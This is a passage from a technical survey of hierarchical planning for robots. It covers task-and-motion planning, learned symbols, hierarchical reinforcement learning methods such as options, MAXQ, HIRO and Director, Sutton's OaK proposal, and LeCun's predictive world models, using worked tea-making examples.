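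The largest test used a model of a house with six connected rooms, where the robot had to vacuum and mop every floor and put stray objects in a closet. The job took 65 steps, which would have been infeasible to plan all at once. The system made 169 separate plans, the longest of which had seven steps. In *Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now*, the same researchers applied the approach to simulated kitchen problems that needed about 100 pick or place operations.

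Committing early to a first step may leave the world in a state that makes the second harder, and the robot then has to undo its work. The researchers' guarantee that the system eventually reaches its goal assumes that the robot can reverse every action. That holds for moving a box, but not for pouring boiling water into the wrong cup. The hierarchy also didn't help with a small problem in which two blocks had to swap places, because the robot can't finish with one block before starting on the other. The system made 22 plans for eight steps.

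### Getting the symbols from the skills

In all of these systems, a person decides which facts the planner uses. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, showed how a robot could work out those facts from its skills. They treat a skill as an option. A symbol is the name of a set of detailed states, together with a test for whether the robot is in one of them. For example, "at the table" names every state in which the robot is close enough to the table to count as being there.

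Which sets does a planner need? Let $\text{Pre}(o)$ be the set of states in which skill $o$ can start, and $\text{Eff}(o)$ the set in which it can end. For skills that end in the same set wherever they begin, a plan $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n$ is certain to work from a state $s_0$ when

$$s_0 \in \text{Pre}(o_1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Eff}(o_i) \subseteq \text{Pre}(o_{i+1}) \ \text{ for every } i < n$$

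Suppose "grasp the kettle" sometimes ends with the spout facing backwards, and "pour" can't start from there. Then $\text{Eff}(\text{grasp})$ is not contained in $\text{Pre}(\text{pour})$, and the planner has to put a skill for turning the kettle between them. A robot with ten such skills has 100 ordered pairs to compare. Once it has compared them, it can tell whether a plan of any length will work without looking at a detailed state again. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, by the same three researchers, proved that symbols for the preconditions and effects of an agent's actions are both necessary and sufficient for planning.

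Most useful skills change a few things and leave the rest as they were. Filling the kettle, for example, doesn't move the cup. The method turns such skills into operators much like those of STRIPS, written in a standard language that existing planners can read. With these operators, an ordinary planner took a few milliseconds to solve the task in a simulated playroom whose state consists of 33 numbers. For skills with uncertain results, the method replaces the sets with probability distributions, so the planner can calculate a plan's chance of success. A real robot also learned symbols from its own 3D camera data, map positions and joint angles. One symbol corresponded to "the cupboard door is open", which the robot had to check before reaching for a bottle inside.

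This removes half of the circular dependence between skills and descriptions, because the right description follows from the skills. The skills must still come from another source, and the robot must try them many times to learn where each one starts and ends.

*STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns symbols from images. It trains on pairs of images taken before and after a labeled action. A neural network groups the images into abstract states and links the states into a graph. A constraint solver then searches for yes-or-no facts, and operators over them, that account for every link. Nobody names the facts in advance. On simulated and real object-rearrangement tasks, the system planned over long horizons better than methods that predict one image after another.

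### Two systems from 2026

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *H-WM*, put a symbolic planner above a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. The planner is a small language model fine-tuned on examples of symbolic plans. It proposes actions, predicts the list of facts that will hold after each one, and scores the partial plans. A second network takes the next action, the predicted facts and the current camera image, and predicts a latent representation of what the camera will see after that action. The VLA receives the action and this representation, and moves the arm until a classifier detects that the step is finished. The second network makes one prediction per step, each from a new image, so its mistakes don't compound.

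The team tested the system on five simulated tasks of five to seven steps, such as putting two items in a drawer, closing it and placing a bowl on top. The VLAs had trained on the original benchmark, whose tasks have one to three steps. The same VLA, π0.5, controlled the arm in every row of this table.

| Guidance for the VLA | Whole tasks completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 55.3% |
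| Steps in ordinary language | 26.8% | 66.8% |
| Symbolic plan | 48.4% | 73.2% |
| Symbolic plan and a generated image of each result | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| Symbolic plan and a latent prediction of each result | 64.8% | 84.9% |

Without guidance, the VLA often skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. The symbolic plan alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the predicted view helped more in some tasks than in others. When the robot had to put a bowl, a bottle of dressing and a pudding on a tray, adding the view raised success from 4% to 42%.

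An average success rate of 64.8% over about six steps corresponds to roughly 93% per step. At that rate, a 20-step task would succeed less than a quarter of the time. On a different benchmark with tasks of up to 20 steps, the full system completed 11% and the unguided VLA about 2%. On the original short tasks, the full system reached 93.5%, second among seven systems. A classical planner never returns a plan with an unmet precondition, but a language model that has learned the rules from examples can.

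Another weakness of classical planning is that it starts from a complete list of the objects in the scene. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) points out that some facts only become known once the robot acts. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) presents ROBUST-TAMP for this situation. In one of its tasks, the robot has to put groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a lidded box, but when it opens the box it finds a phone inside.

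The system first checks whether the discovery affects the plan. If the phone lies where a mug should go, the robot has to move it; otherwise the plan stays the same. A hidden tin of food affects the plan wherever it lies, because it belongs in the cupboard. If the plan needs correcting, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters writes the extra steps while the robot carries on with any work that the correction won't affect. A conventional program then checks the new steps and inserts them into the remaining plan.

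ROBUST-TAMP succeeded in 92.1% of 140 simulated trials, compared with 45.0% for the best of four other systems. Part of that gap comes from the set-up. One of the other systems plans only once, before any hidden object appears, and another could not represent cooking, which five of the 14 task versions required. ROBUST-TAMP also had three worked examples in its prompt for the cooking tasks, while the other systems had two. Without any examples, the scores were 68.6% and 43.6%. The examples raised ROBUST-TAMP's success on the cooking tasks from 22% to 88%.

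The failure records are good evidence for explicit plans. Only 44 of the 140 trials ran without a recorded failure, but the system recovered in 85 of the other 96. It caught 179 of its 257 failures while checking a plan, before the arm acted on it. When the model rewrote the whole remaining plan after each discovery instead of making small repairs, success fell from 95% to 75% on the kitchen tasks and from 87% to 57% on the cooking tasks. The system is slow, however. An average trial lasted 449 seconds, and the model's computing time averaged 355 seconds.

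### What people still supply

*Search, Ground, Plan* (2026) observes that a classical TAMP system needs a person to specify the predicates, the actions, the relevant objects and the relations between them. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also had to rank the preconditions and write procedures that suggested paths and parking places for objects.

Foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data, now do some of this work. In *TAMPAgent* (2026), an AI agent writes the planning problem from what it observes and chooses tools to find grasps and paths. The robot moves only after the tools have verified that the next action meets every constraint. The agent then replans from a new observation. For example, if a cup blocks every grasp of the target, the agent adds a step to move the cup.

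These systems still require a good deal of manual work. Huang and colleagues labelled their training data with hand-designed detectors for each fact and then corrected the labels by hand. Vijayakumar and colleagues wrote out the preconditions and effects of every action, defined the regions where objects could go, and recorded some of the motions for opening lids. In their simulated trials, the planner also received the list of visible objects and their positions from the simulator.

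Standard TAMP also covers only part of making tea. Garrett and colleagues limit their survey to rigid objects of known shape, a fully known world and actions whose results are certain. They list liquids and deformable objects among the extensions that still need work, and a tea robot has to handle hot water and a wet teabag.

Skills are the largest part of what people supply, and a planner can only arrange the skills it has. In ROBUST-TAMP, pick and place are engineered programs, while the VLA in H-WM learned its movements from demonstrations.

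## Learning the levels from reward

A symbolic planner can only use skills that somebody has given it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning tries to remove this limit by having an agent discover useful behaviours through trial and error, learn what each one leads to, and plan with them. Its supporters doubt that engineers could list the right behaviours in advance, since many depend on a particular body in a particular place. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, the researcher Khurram Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who often have their own odd terms for very specific movements, or no names for them.

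### The value of an option

In 1999, Sutton and colleagues defined an option as having a start set, a policy and a termination rule. The termination rule, $\beta(s)$, gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$. For "fill the kettle", the start set could be every state in which the robot holds the kettle under the tap, and $\beta$ would be 1 once the water reaches the mark and 0 before then. A more general version lets the rule depend on everything that has happened since the option began, so the robot can also give up after a minute if the tap is dry.

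A single small movement also counts as an option, one that always ends after one tick, so a planner can mix movements and longer behaviours.

To choose among options, the agent needs to know how much reward each one collects, where it ends, and how long it takes. If an option $o$ starts in state $s$ and ends $k$ ticks later in state $s'$, the value of $s$ under the best choice is

$$V(s) = \max_{o} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s') \,\right]$$

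The rewards $r_1$ to $r_k$ arrive while the option runs, and each is discounted according to its own delay. Everything after the option is discounted by $\gamma^k$, because $k$ ticks have passed.

Take a corridor of ten cells in a row, with a doorway at cell 5 and a reward of 1 for entering cell 10. The discount factor is 0.9, which Sutton and colleagues also used in their grid examples. The agent has two options. "Walk to the doorway" can start in cells 1 to 4 and ends at cell 5. "Walk to the end" can start in cells 5 to 9 and ends at cell 10. From cell 5 the second option takes five steps and earns its reward on the fifth, so

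$$V(5) = 0.9^4 \times 1 \approx 0.656$$

From cell 1 the first option takes four steps and earns nothing on the way:

$$V(1) = 0 + 0.9^4 \times 0.656 \approx 0.430$$

Counting nine single steps gives the same value, $0.9^8 \approx 0.430$, although the agent made only two decisions. The two calculations agree because of the factor $\gamma^k$. If the agent discounted each option as though it lasted one step, cell 1 would have a value of 0.9 however long the corridor was, and a short route would look no better than a long one.

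An agent can learn these values without a model by correcting an estimate $Q(s,o)$ each time an option ends:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward from the whole option and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the agent already knows that cell 5 is worth 0.656 and $\alpha$ is 1/8, its first walk from cell 1 to the doorway raises the estimate from 0 to 0.054. Later walks bring it closer to 0.430.

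An agent can lose reward if it always finishes every option it starts. If a hatch at cell 3 leads to the reward in three steps, an agent committed to "walk to the doorway" goes past it. An agent that compares its choices at every step finds that carrying on from cell 3 is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$ and the hatch is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so it switches. This raises the value of the journey from cell 1 from 0.430 to 0.656. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent that interrupts options like this can do better than its plan predicted.

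They tested learning on the four-room grid, where each move went in the wrong direction one time in three. Agents with options for walking to each hallway reached the goal much sooner than agents with only single moves, even on the first attempt. When the goal was in the middle of a room, however, an agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between hallways. Adding single moves largely fixed this.

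If the models of the options are correct, an agent that plans with them will achieve the value it planned, which is generally not guaranteed when it plans with merged states. But people wrote the hallway options and supplied their models, so the experiment showed how useful good options are but not how an agent could find them.

### Managers, workers and task trees

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) proposes a different division of labour, among a chain of learning programs called managers and sub-managers. Each manager sets a task for the program below it, and only the lowest level acts directly in the world.

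The chain follows two rules. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for doing what it asked, whether or not the request was sensible. A low-level program can therefore become competent long before the whole system first reaches its goal. Under information hiding, each level gets only the detail it needs for its own choices, and isn't told what its manager was asked to do.

Dayan and Hinton tested this on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. The top level covered the whole maze, and each region split into four smaller ones at the next level down. A manager at a middle level could tell the level below to go north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or to search the present region for the goal. At first the feudal system was slower than flat Q-learning, because many small moves didn't carry out any order. Later it reached the goal much faster than Q-learning,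 and the same pattern appeared when they moved the goal. They had put little effort into tuning either learner, so the size of the gap means little.

They also named two weaknesses. Each program has to learn to obey every order its manager might give, including useless ones. And a manager with a coarse view may lack a fact needed for success, which can make the task impossible to solve at that level. Dietterich called this use of state abstraction unsafe because it gives the learner an incomplete view of its situation. Dayan and Hinton had no proof that their method would settle on a good policy. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a later proof that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. The proof doesn't extend to the deep networks that most later systems use.

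Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, starts from a tree of tasks written by a programmer. The taxi's root task, for example, splits into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both use the subtask of driving somewhere. As Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, explains, the value of the whole problem is then a sum of values from the smaller ones. For a parent task $i$, a state $s$ and a subtask $a$,

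$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent expects during the subtask, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it expects afterwards while finishing the parent task. Suppose each move or pick-up gives a reward of −1 and a delivery gives 20. If the taxi is three moves from the passenger, and the destination is four moves further on, driving to the passenger has a value of −3. Picking up the passenger completes the first subtask and adds −1. The rest of the job adds −4 + 20 = 16, for a total of 12. The taxi can reuse the −3 for any three-move drive, whether collecting a passenger or delivering one.

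MAXQ's learning rule reaches what Dietterich calls recursive optimality, meaning that each task has the best policy given the policies of the tasks below it, but the overall policy can still be poor. Suppose the tea robot has a subtask of leaving the pantry, which has two doors. The first is 3 steps away and leaves 10 more steps to the kettle, while the second is 5 steps away and leaves only 2. A robot that learns to leave the pantry as fast as possible takes the first door and walks 13 steps instead of 7. The programmer can fix this with a pseudo-reward, an artificial bonus for finishing at the better door. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that the bonus affects only how the subtask's policy is learned and doesn't enter the value function. A person still has to know which door is better, or at least that the doors matter.

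### Option-critic and its vanishing options

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a method that learns the options themselves from the task's reward, with no subgoals or extra rewards. A neural network represents the policies and termination rules of a fixed number of options. A second component, the critic, estimates how good each option is in each state. It learns faster than the options change, so its estimates stay roughly current.

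Two rules update the options. The first makes an action more likely under an option if it led to high reward. The second adjusts how likely an option is to end. When the agent arrives in a state, the method compares the value of continuing the current option, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again, $V(s)$. The option becomes less likely to end in that state if continuing is better, and more likely if choosing again is better.

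The experiments used the four rooms, a pinball game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles, and several Atari games. The agents with options learned reusable behaviour from reward alone, and they recovered faster than flat learners when the goal in the four rooms moved after 1,000 attempts.

But the learned options tend to disappear because of the second rule. If an agent always picks the best option, then $V(s) = \max_o Q(s,o)$, so continuing the current option is at best as good as choosing again. Whenever another option has even a slightly higher value, the rule makes the current one more likely to end, and nothing ever makes it less likely. Over time the options shrink to single steps. Maximising reward doesn't prevent this, since, as *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out, single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process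 optimally.

The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin $\eta$ by which a new option must beat the present one before the agent switches. If the present option is worth 0.70, the best alternative is worth 0.72 and $\eta$ is 0.05, the agent carries on. An engineer has to set the margin, and the options still shrink if it is too small. If it is too large, the agent never switches, so one option handles the whole task and the agent is flat again. One option can also take over without any margin, because an option that is slightly better early in training gets more use, improves faster and pulls further ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the underlying conflict between efficient long options and flexible short ones, and reports that agents can learn about short options from experience with long ones.

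The same two rules are now used beyond their original purpose. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) starts from them to study mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input to a few of many specialised subnetworks.

### Subgoals for a worker that keeps changing

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought the 1993 idea of feudal reinforcement learning into deep learning, with one manager and one worker. Every so often the manager outputs a direction in the latent space, and the worker earns an extra reward for moving the latent state that way. A direction is easier to follow than a particular target point, and the same direction can be useful in many parts of the space.

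It would have been simpler to train both as one network, with the manager's outputs adjusted to whatever helped the worker. The goals would then have been internal signals with no meaning of their own. The manager has a separate learning rule instead, which Klissarov and colleagues write as

$$\nabla g_t = \big(Q(s_t,g_t) - V(s_t)\big)\;\nabla\, d_{\cos}\!\left(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t\right)$$

The manager's goal is $g_t$, and $s_{t+c} - s_t$ is the change in the latent state over the next $c$ steps. The function $d_{\cos}$ is 1 when two directions agree and −1 when they are opposite. If the goal pointed right and the state moved up and to the right, the rule turns the goal towards the state's direction when the outcome was better than expected, and away from it when the outcome was worse.

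The manager and the worker can also use different discount factors. With 0.99 for the manager and 0.95 for the worker, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its weight for the manager and 8% for the worker. In tests on Atari games and a maze in which the agent had to remember the location of a hidden platform, the system did much better than a strong flat network on tasks with delayed rewards or a need for memory.

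HIRO, the method in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses plainer subgoals. Its manager asks for a change in the robot's state, such as two metres forward, and sets a new subgoal every few steps. *SHIRO* (2022) gives the worker's reward as

$$r = -\left\| s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \right\|_2$$

which is the distance that remains between the new state and the one the manager asked for. A robot at position 0 with a subgoal of +2 metres that moves 0.1 metres gets a reward of −1.9.

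HIRO trains repeatedly on saved experience, so it needs less new experience, but old records become misleading as the worker improves. Early in training, for example, the manager sets a subgoal of two metres forward, and the worker moves 30 centimetres to the left. The stored record pairs that subgoal with a bad result. After more training, the worker can reach the subgoal, but a manager that learns from the old record will avoid it.

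HIRO's solution is to rewrite the record before using it.

1. Take a stored stretch of experience, with its states, its movements and the old subgoal.
2. Collect about ten candidate subgoals. They include the old one, the change in state that really occurred, and random variations on it.
3. For each candidate, compute what today's worker would do in the stored states.
4. Replace the old subgoal with the candidate whose movements best match the stored ones.

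In the example, the record would now pair "30 centimetres to the left" with the bad result, which is correct for the current worker. The recorded movements and rewards don't change.

The tests used a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through mazes, push a block out of its way, or push one into a gap and walk across. HIRO learned these tasks from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time. The evidence for relabelling is more mixed. Nachum and colleagues, who designed HIRO, found a significant benefit overall, but training without relabelling could also do quite well. They also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the moving target. A worker that kept learning met its subgoals better as the robot reached new parts of the environment, but the comparison also convinced them that their relabelling correction was imperfect. In 2019, Nachum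 and colleagues argued that most of the gain from hierarchies like this comes from better exploration.

A second way to rewrite the record is to replace the subgoal with the state the worker reached, as if that had been the manager's goal. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared this method with HIRO's on a U-shaped maze, averaging over at least five runs. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's did better. Engineers still use these designs as starting points for wheeled robots, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes FeUdal Networks, HIRO and MAXQ as background to its experiments.

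### Both levels from one value function

HIRO's problem comes from training two policies that depend on each other. *HIQL* (2023) avoids most of it by first learning a single value function, then extracting both policies from it. It learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

The value function $V(s,g)$ estimates how close state $s$ is to any goal $g$, and the method can learn it from sequences of states without knowing the actions. Both policies then imitate the recorded behaviour, but they give more weight to the parts that made progress. For a recorded state $s_t$, the state $k$ steps later, $s_{t+k}$, serves as a possible subgoal. The weights are

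$$w_{\text{high}} = e^{\,b\,[V(s_{t+k},\,g) - V(s_t,\,g)]} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{low}} = e^{\,b\,[V(s_{t+1},\,s_{t+k}) - V(s_t,\,s_{t+k})]}$$

where $b$ sets how strongly progress counts. The planning level learns to propose subgoals that brought the agent nearer to the final goal, and the control level learns the actions that brought it nearer to the subgoal. Neither policy affects the value function, so neither is a moving target for the other.

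Two levels help here even though they add no new information, because a value function is least reliable far from the goal. Let $V$ be minus the number of steps to the goal, with a random error of 5% of that number, independent for each state. When the goal is 100 steps away, a flat agent has to tell a state 99 steps away from one 101 steps away. Each estimate is off by about 5 steps, so the agent chooses correctly 61% of the time. A planning level compares subgoals 20 steps forward and 20 steps back, whose distances to the goal differ by 40 steps, and almost always chooses correctly. The control level then aims at a subgoal 20 steps away, where the errors are about one step, and picks the better move 92% of the time.

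HIQL was tested on four-legged robots in large mazes, simulated kitchen and block tasks, and mazes seen only as images. It solved long tasks on which earlier offline methods failed, and it could use recordings that lacked actions. However, its value function ignores actions, which can make it inaccurate when outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, if a person once happened to hand the robot a full kettle, the value function may treat the full kettle as something the robot can bring about.

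### Goals inside a world model

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), by Danijar Hafner's team, presents Director, a system that combines a manager and a worker with a learned world model. The manager and the worker train on sequences of latent states that the model generates, so most of their practice takes no time in the real environment.

If the manager could choose any latent state as a goal, it would have far too many options, most of them meaningless, so Director trains a goal autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns a latent state into a short code and back. The code has eight symbols with eight possible values each, so the manager chooses from about 17 million codes instead of a continuous space with over a thousand dimensions. The manager picks a code every eight steps, the decoder turns it into a latent state, and the worker tries to reach that state. The manager also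 earns a bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reproduces badly, because the agent has usually seen few states like them.

In Director's hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross three-dimensional mazes using only its camera and joint sensors, with reward only at the end. Earlier systems had relied on the robot's coordinates or a view from above. Director did better than methods designed for exploration, and it also learned Atari games and ordinary control tasks with no change in design. The world model can turn a goal back into an image, so a person can see what goal the manager has set.

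*Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Director's world model predicts one small step at a time, so the manager has no model of what its own decisions lead to. *Forecaster* (2023) added such a model, trained on jumps between goals, and used it to search a tree of possible goal sequences. It showed promising results with the four-legged robot in mazes. The 2024 paper built a stack of world models at different timescales and trained an agent on each, but this didn't beat ordinary methods on final reward. The main problem was that the upper agent learned to choose plans that scored well only because the abstract model was wrong. In 2026, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* returned to using subgoals predicted by a long-horizon model, but without training on reward.

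### Sutton's OaK proposal

In all these systems, a designer fixes the number of levels, the time between subgoals or the number of options, and training eventually stops. Richard Sutton wants an agent that keeps adding levels for as long as it runs. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises his proposal, OaK, which stands for "options and knowledge". The agent would repeat five steps indefinitely.

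1. Construct a feature, a number that the agent computes from its experience. One might be high whenever the kettle holds hot water.
2. Pose a subtask, which is to reach a state where the feature is high.
3. Learn an option that solves the subtask.
4. Learn a model of the option, covering where it ends and what reward it collects.
5. Plan with the model.

New options change what the agent experiences, and it can build new features from that experience, repeating the cycle at higher levels. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Sutton, speaking at MIT, showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described the play as a child setting itself problems. Nobody can build in every possible subtask, so the agent has to create its own.

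The second step has the most worked-out theory, from Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Most earlier methods set subtasks that ignored the task's reward, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. The 2022 work keeps the original reward while the option runs and adds a bonus at the end. For feature $i$, the value of stopping in state $s$ is

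$$z_i(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w}_i - w_i)\, x_i(s)$$

Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of the state's value, $x_i(s)$ is the feature, $w_i$ is how much the feature now adds to the estimate, and $\bar{w}_i$ is one of the largest amounts it has ever added. Hot water might add 0.1 at night, when nobody wants tea, and 0.8 in the morning. At night, a state with an estimated value of 0.3 and hot water in the kettle then has a stopping value of 0.3 + (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.0. The robot can therefore learn at night how to boil water efficiently and have the option ready by morning. A feature whose contribution never changes is not worth making into a subtask.

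An example with two rooms joined by a hallway shows why options should take reward into account. The straight path to the hallway crosses a field where each step gives a reward of −1, and the best route, with a value of $0.99^{17} \approx 0.843$, goes around it. An option that took the shortest path to the hallway made planning slower than having no option at all. This may be because any added option requires extra look-ahead in each state, or because this one was too rarely part of a good route to help. An option that respected the reward went around the field and made planning much faster. In an environment with random outcomes, option models from reward-respecting subtasks were also much more likely to be useful than those from option-critic or from shortest paths.

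These experiments took the features as given, and OaK needs the agent to invent them.

| Step | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Construct a feature | Adding random units to a network and keeping those that prove useful | A reliable way to build new features out of earlier ones |
| Pose a subtask | Reward-respecting subtasks | A tested way to rank a large, growing set of features |
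| Learn the option and its model | Standard algorithms, when someone supplies the features | The same with a deep network that never stops learning |
| Plan | Repeated value updates in small grids | A demonstration at scale |

Continual learning is the unsolved problem that blocks progress on most of the others. A deep network that trains on one new experience at a time tends to overwrite what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Over long training it can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. These problems would make OaK unworkable, since every option and model has to stay accurate while the agent changes. Sutton told the MIT audience that the field still lacks a reliable solution, and said this was the main reason he has no large-scale example to show.

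Sutton has two ideas for curing catastrophic forgetting. The first is to have the network learn a separate learning speed for each weight, so that a new example alters only the weights that should change. The second is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new random units to the network while ordinary training selects the useful ones. In the 2026 interview, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. Javed added that nobody could simply apply such methods to an existing large model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to pursue this work. He founded Oak Lab with Javed, and he considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's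 *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

An agent that keeps creating options must also discard some, since each one adds a choice to every plan. Sutton's outline includes a step for this, in which the agent records how useful each feature, option and model has been. That step can't be tested properly until the other steps work.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton also said that his field has no case of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, but Meta's robot-arm planner does this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself. That version is closer to the truth, though Forecaster is a small exception because its manager searches over goals from a code that the system learned on its own. It did so only in simulated mazes, with the eight-step interval fixed in advance.

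## Stacked predictive models of the world

An agent that learns from reward gets little information from each attempt. In the tea task, it issues 30,000 motor commands and receives one number indicating whether the cup is ready. According to a lecture by LeCun (2022), a reward occasionally supplies a few bits, while predicting the next frames of a video supplies millions of bits per example. An agent that learns mainly by prediction can use every second of camera footage, whether or not it shows anyone making tea.

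Later that year, LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a complete agent built around a predictive model. Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, described the agent as having six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what will happen, a cost module scores how bad a state is, an actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

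The agent can run in two modes. In the fast mode, the actor turns the perceived state straight into an action, which is useful when a cup is about to slip. In the slow mode, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, the cost module scores it, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the score. LeCun (2023) compares the two modes to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2". He describes planning as minimising an energy, a number that falls as the predicted outcome fits the goal better. In the 2022 proposal, the fast mode also learns to copy the slow one, so a robot that has planned many pours could eventually pour without planning.

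LeCun proposed a stack of world models. The lowest forecasts the next moment in detail, and each model above it forecasts further ahead in less detail. The lower levels search for actions that bring about the states the upper levels have chosen. These levels are separate from the design's two modes, which differ in whether the agent searches before it acts.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

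Suppose a model has to predict video of a kettle starting to steam, and the steam is equally likely to drift left or right. If training scores the prediction pixel by pixel, the safest prediction is a faint smear on both sides, which averages the two futures and matches neither. The model also uses much of its capacity to predict steam, reflections and ripples that a robot doesn't need.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder $E$ turns the present image $o_t$ and the next image $o_{t+1}$ into two lists of numbers, and a predictor $F$ forecasts the second list from the first and the action $a_t$. Training lowers the gap between forecast and fact:

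$$\left\| F\big(E(o_t),\, a_t\big) - E(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

The encoder can leave out the steam because the score compares abstract representations instead of pixels. Meta released I-JEPA, an image model that uses this kind of comparison, as the first model based on a key part of the proposal.

Nothing in the formula, however, stops the encoder from leaving out everything. If $E$ outputs a list of zeros for every image and $F$ always predicts zeros, the loss is exactly zero but the representations contain no information about the images. This is called representation collapse. A JEPA therefore also needs a mechanism that keeps information in the representation. *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, a talk summary on the seminar site World Wide, calls for representations that are "simultaneously maximally informative and maximally predictable".

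Researchers have several ways to keep a model from giving every image the same representation. Contrastive methods push the representations of different images apart. Other methods treat the two representations being compared differently, for example by letting only one adjust to reduce the error. VICReg requires each number in the representation to vary across a batch of images and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. Some systems avoid the problem by using a pretrained image encoder and keeping it fixed.

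SIGReg, the remedy in several of the newest systems, works on the whole cloud of representations:

1. Encode a batch of images, so that each becomes a point in a space with, say, 192 dimensions.
2. Draw about a thousand random directions in that space.
3. Project all the points onto each direction, which gives one number per image.
4. Measure how far those numbers depart from a standard bell curve.
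5. Average the departures, multiply by a weight $\lambda$, and add the result to the prediction loss.

A collapsed encoder puts every image at the same point, so every projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. When training goes well, the penalty settles near 1. A prediction loss that falls to zero may mean the encoder has collapsed.

### Two timescales in one latent space

HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, is a simple stack of two world models that work in the latent space of a single encoder. The low-level model $F^{(1)}$ predicts the effect of one small movement, and the high-level model $F^{(2)}$ predicts the effect of a chunk of movements.

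The high-level model needs a compact description of each chunk. A small network, the action encoder, compresses all the movements between two moments into a macro-action, which for the robot arm is a list of four numbers. The team trained this encoder and the high-level model together, without rewards or task labels, on about 130 hours of recorded robot movements. They used clips of up to four seconds, with a randomly chosen moment within each clip as an extra waypoint.

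To plan, the system encodes the present image as $z_1$ and the goal image as $z_g$, and searches for the macro-actions $l_1, \dots, l_H$ whose predicted outcome lies closest to the goal:

$$l^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{l_{1:H}} \left\| z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H};\, z_1) \right\|_1$$

The state predicted after the first macro-action, $\tilde z_1 = F^{(2)}(l^*_1;\, z_1)$, becomes the subgoal. The low-level planner then looks for small movements that lead there:

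$$a^*_{1:h} = \arg\min_{a_{1:h}} \left\| \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h};\, z_1) \right\|_1$$

The robot carries out the first movement, takes a new picture, and repeats both searches. On the arm, the high-level search covers two macro-actions of four numbers each and the low-level search covers two movements of seven numbers each, for a total of 8 + 14 = 22 numbers. The flat planner in the same experiments searches over six movements, or 42 numbers.

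This design avoids much of the circular problem in which neither level can learn until the other is competent. HWM trains both models on the same recordings. It reaches a new subgoal by searching with a model that already covers ordinary movements, so it has no low-level policy that must practise each subgoal.

In tests on a Franka arm, a common research robot, HWM had to pick up a cup or a box and put it elsewhere, given only a picture of the final scene as its goal. Over 50 trials per object, it succeeded in 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, while the flat planner, which used the same low-level model, never succeeded with either. HWM also raised the success rate for opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%. The best ready-made VLA, which received the goal in words and had trained on about 77 times as much data, succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box.

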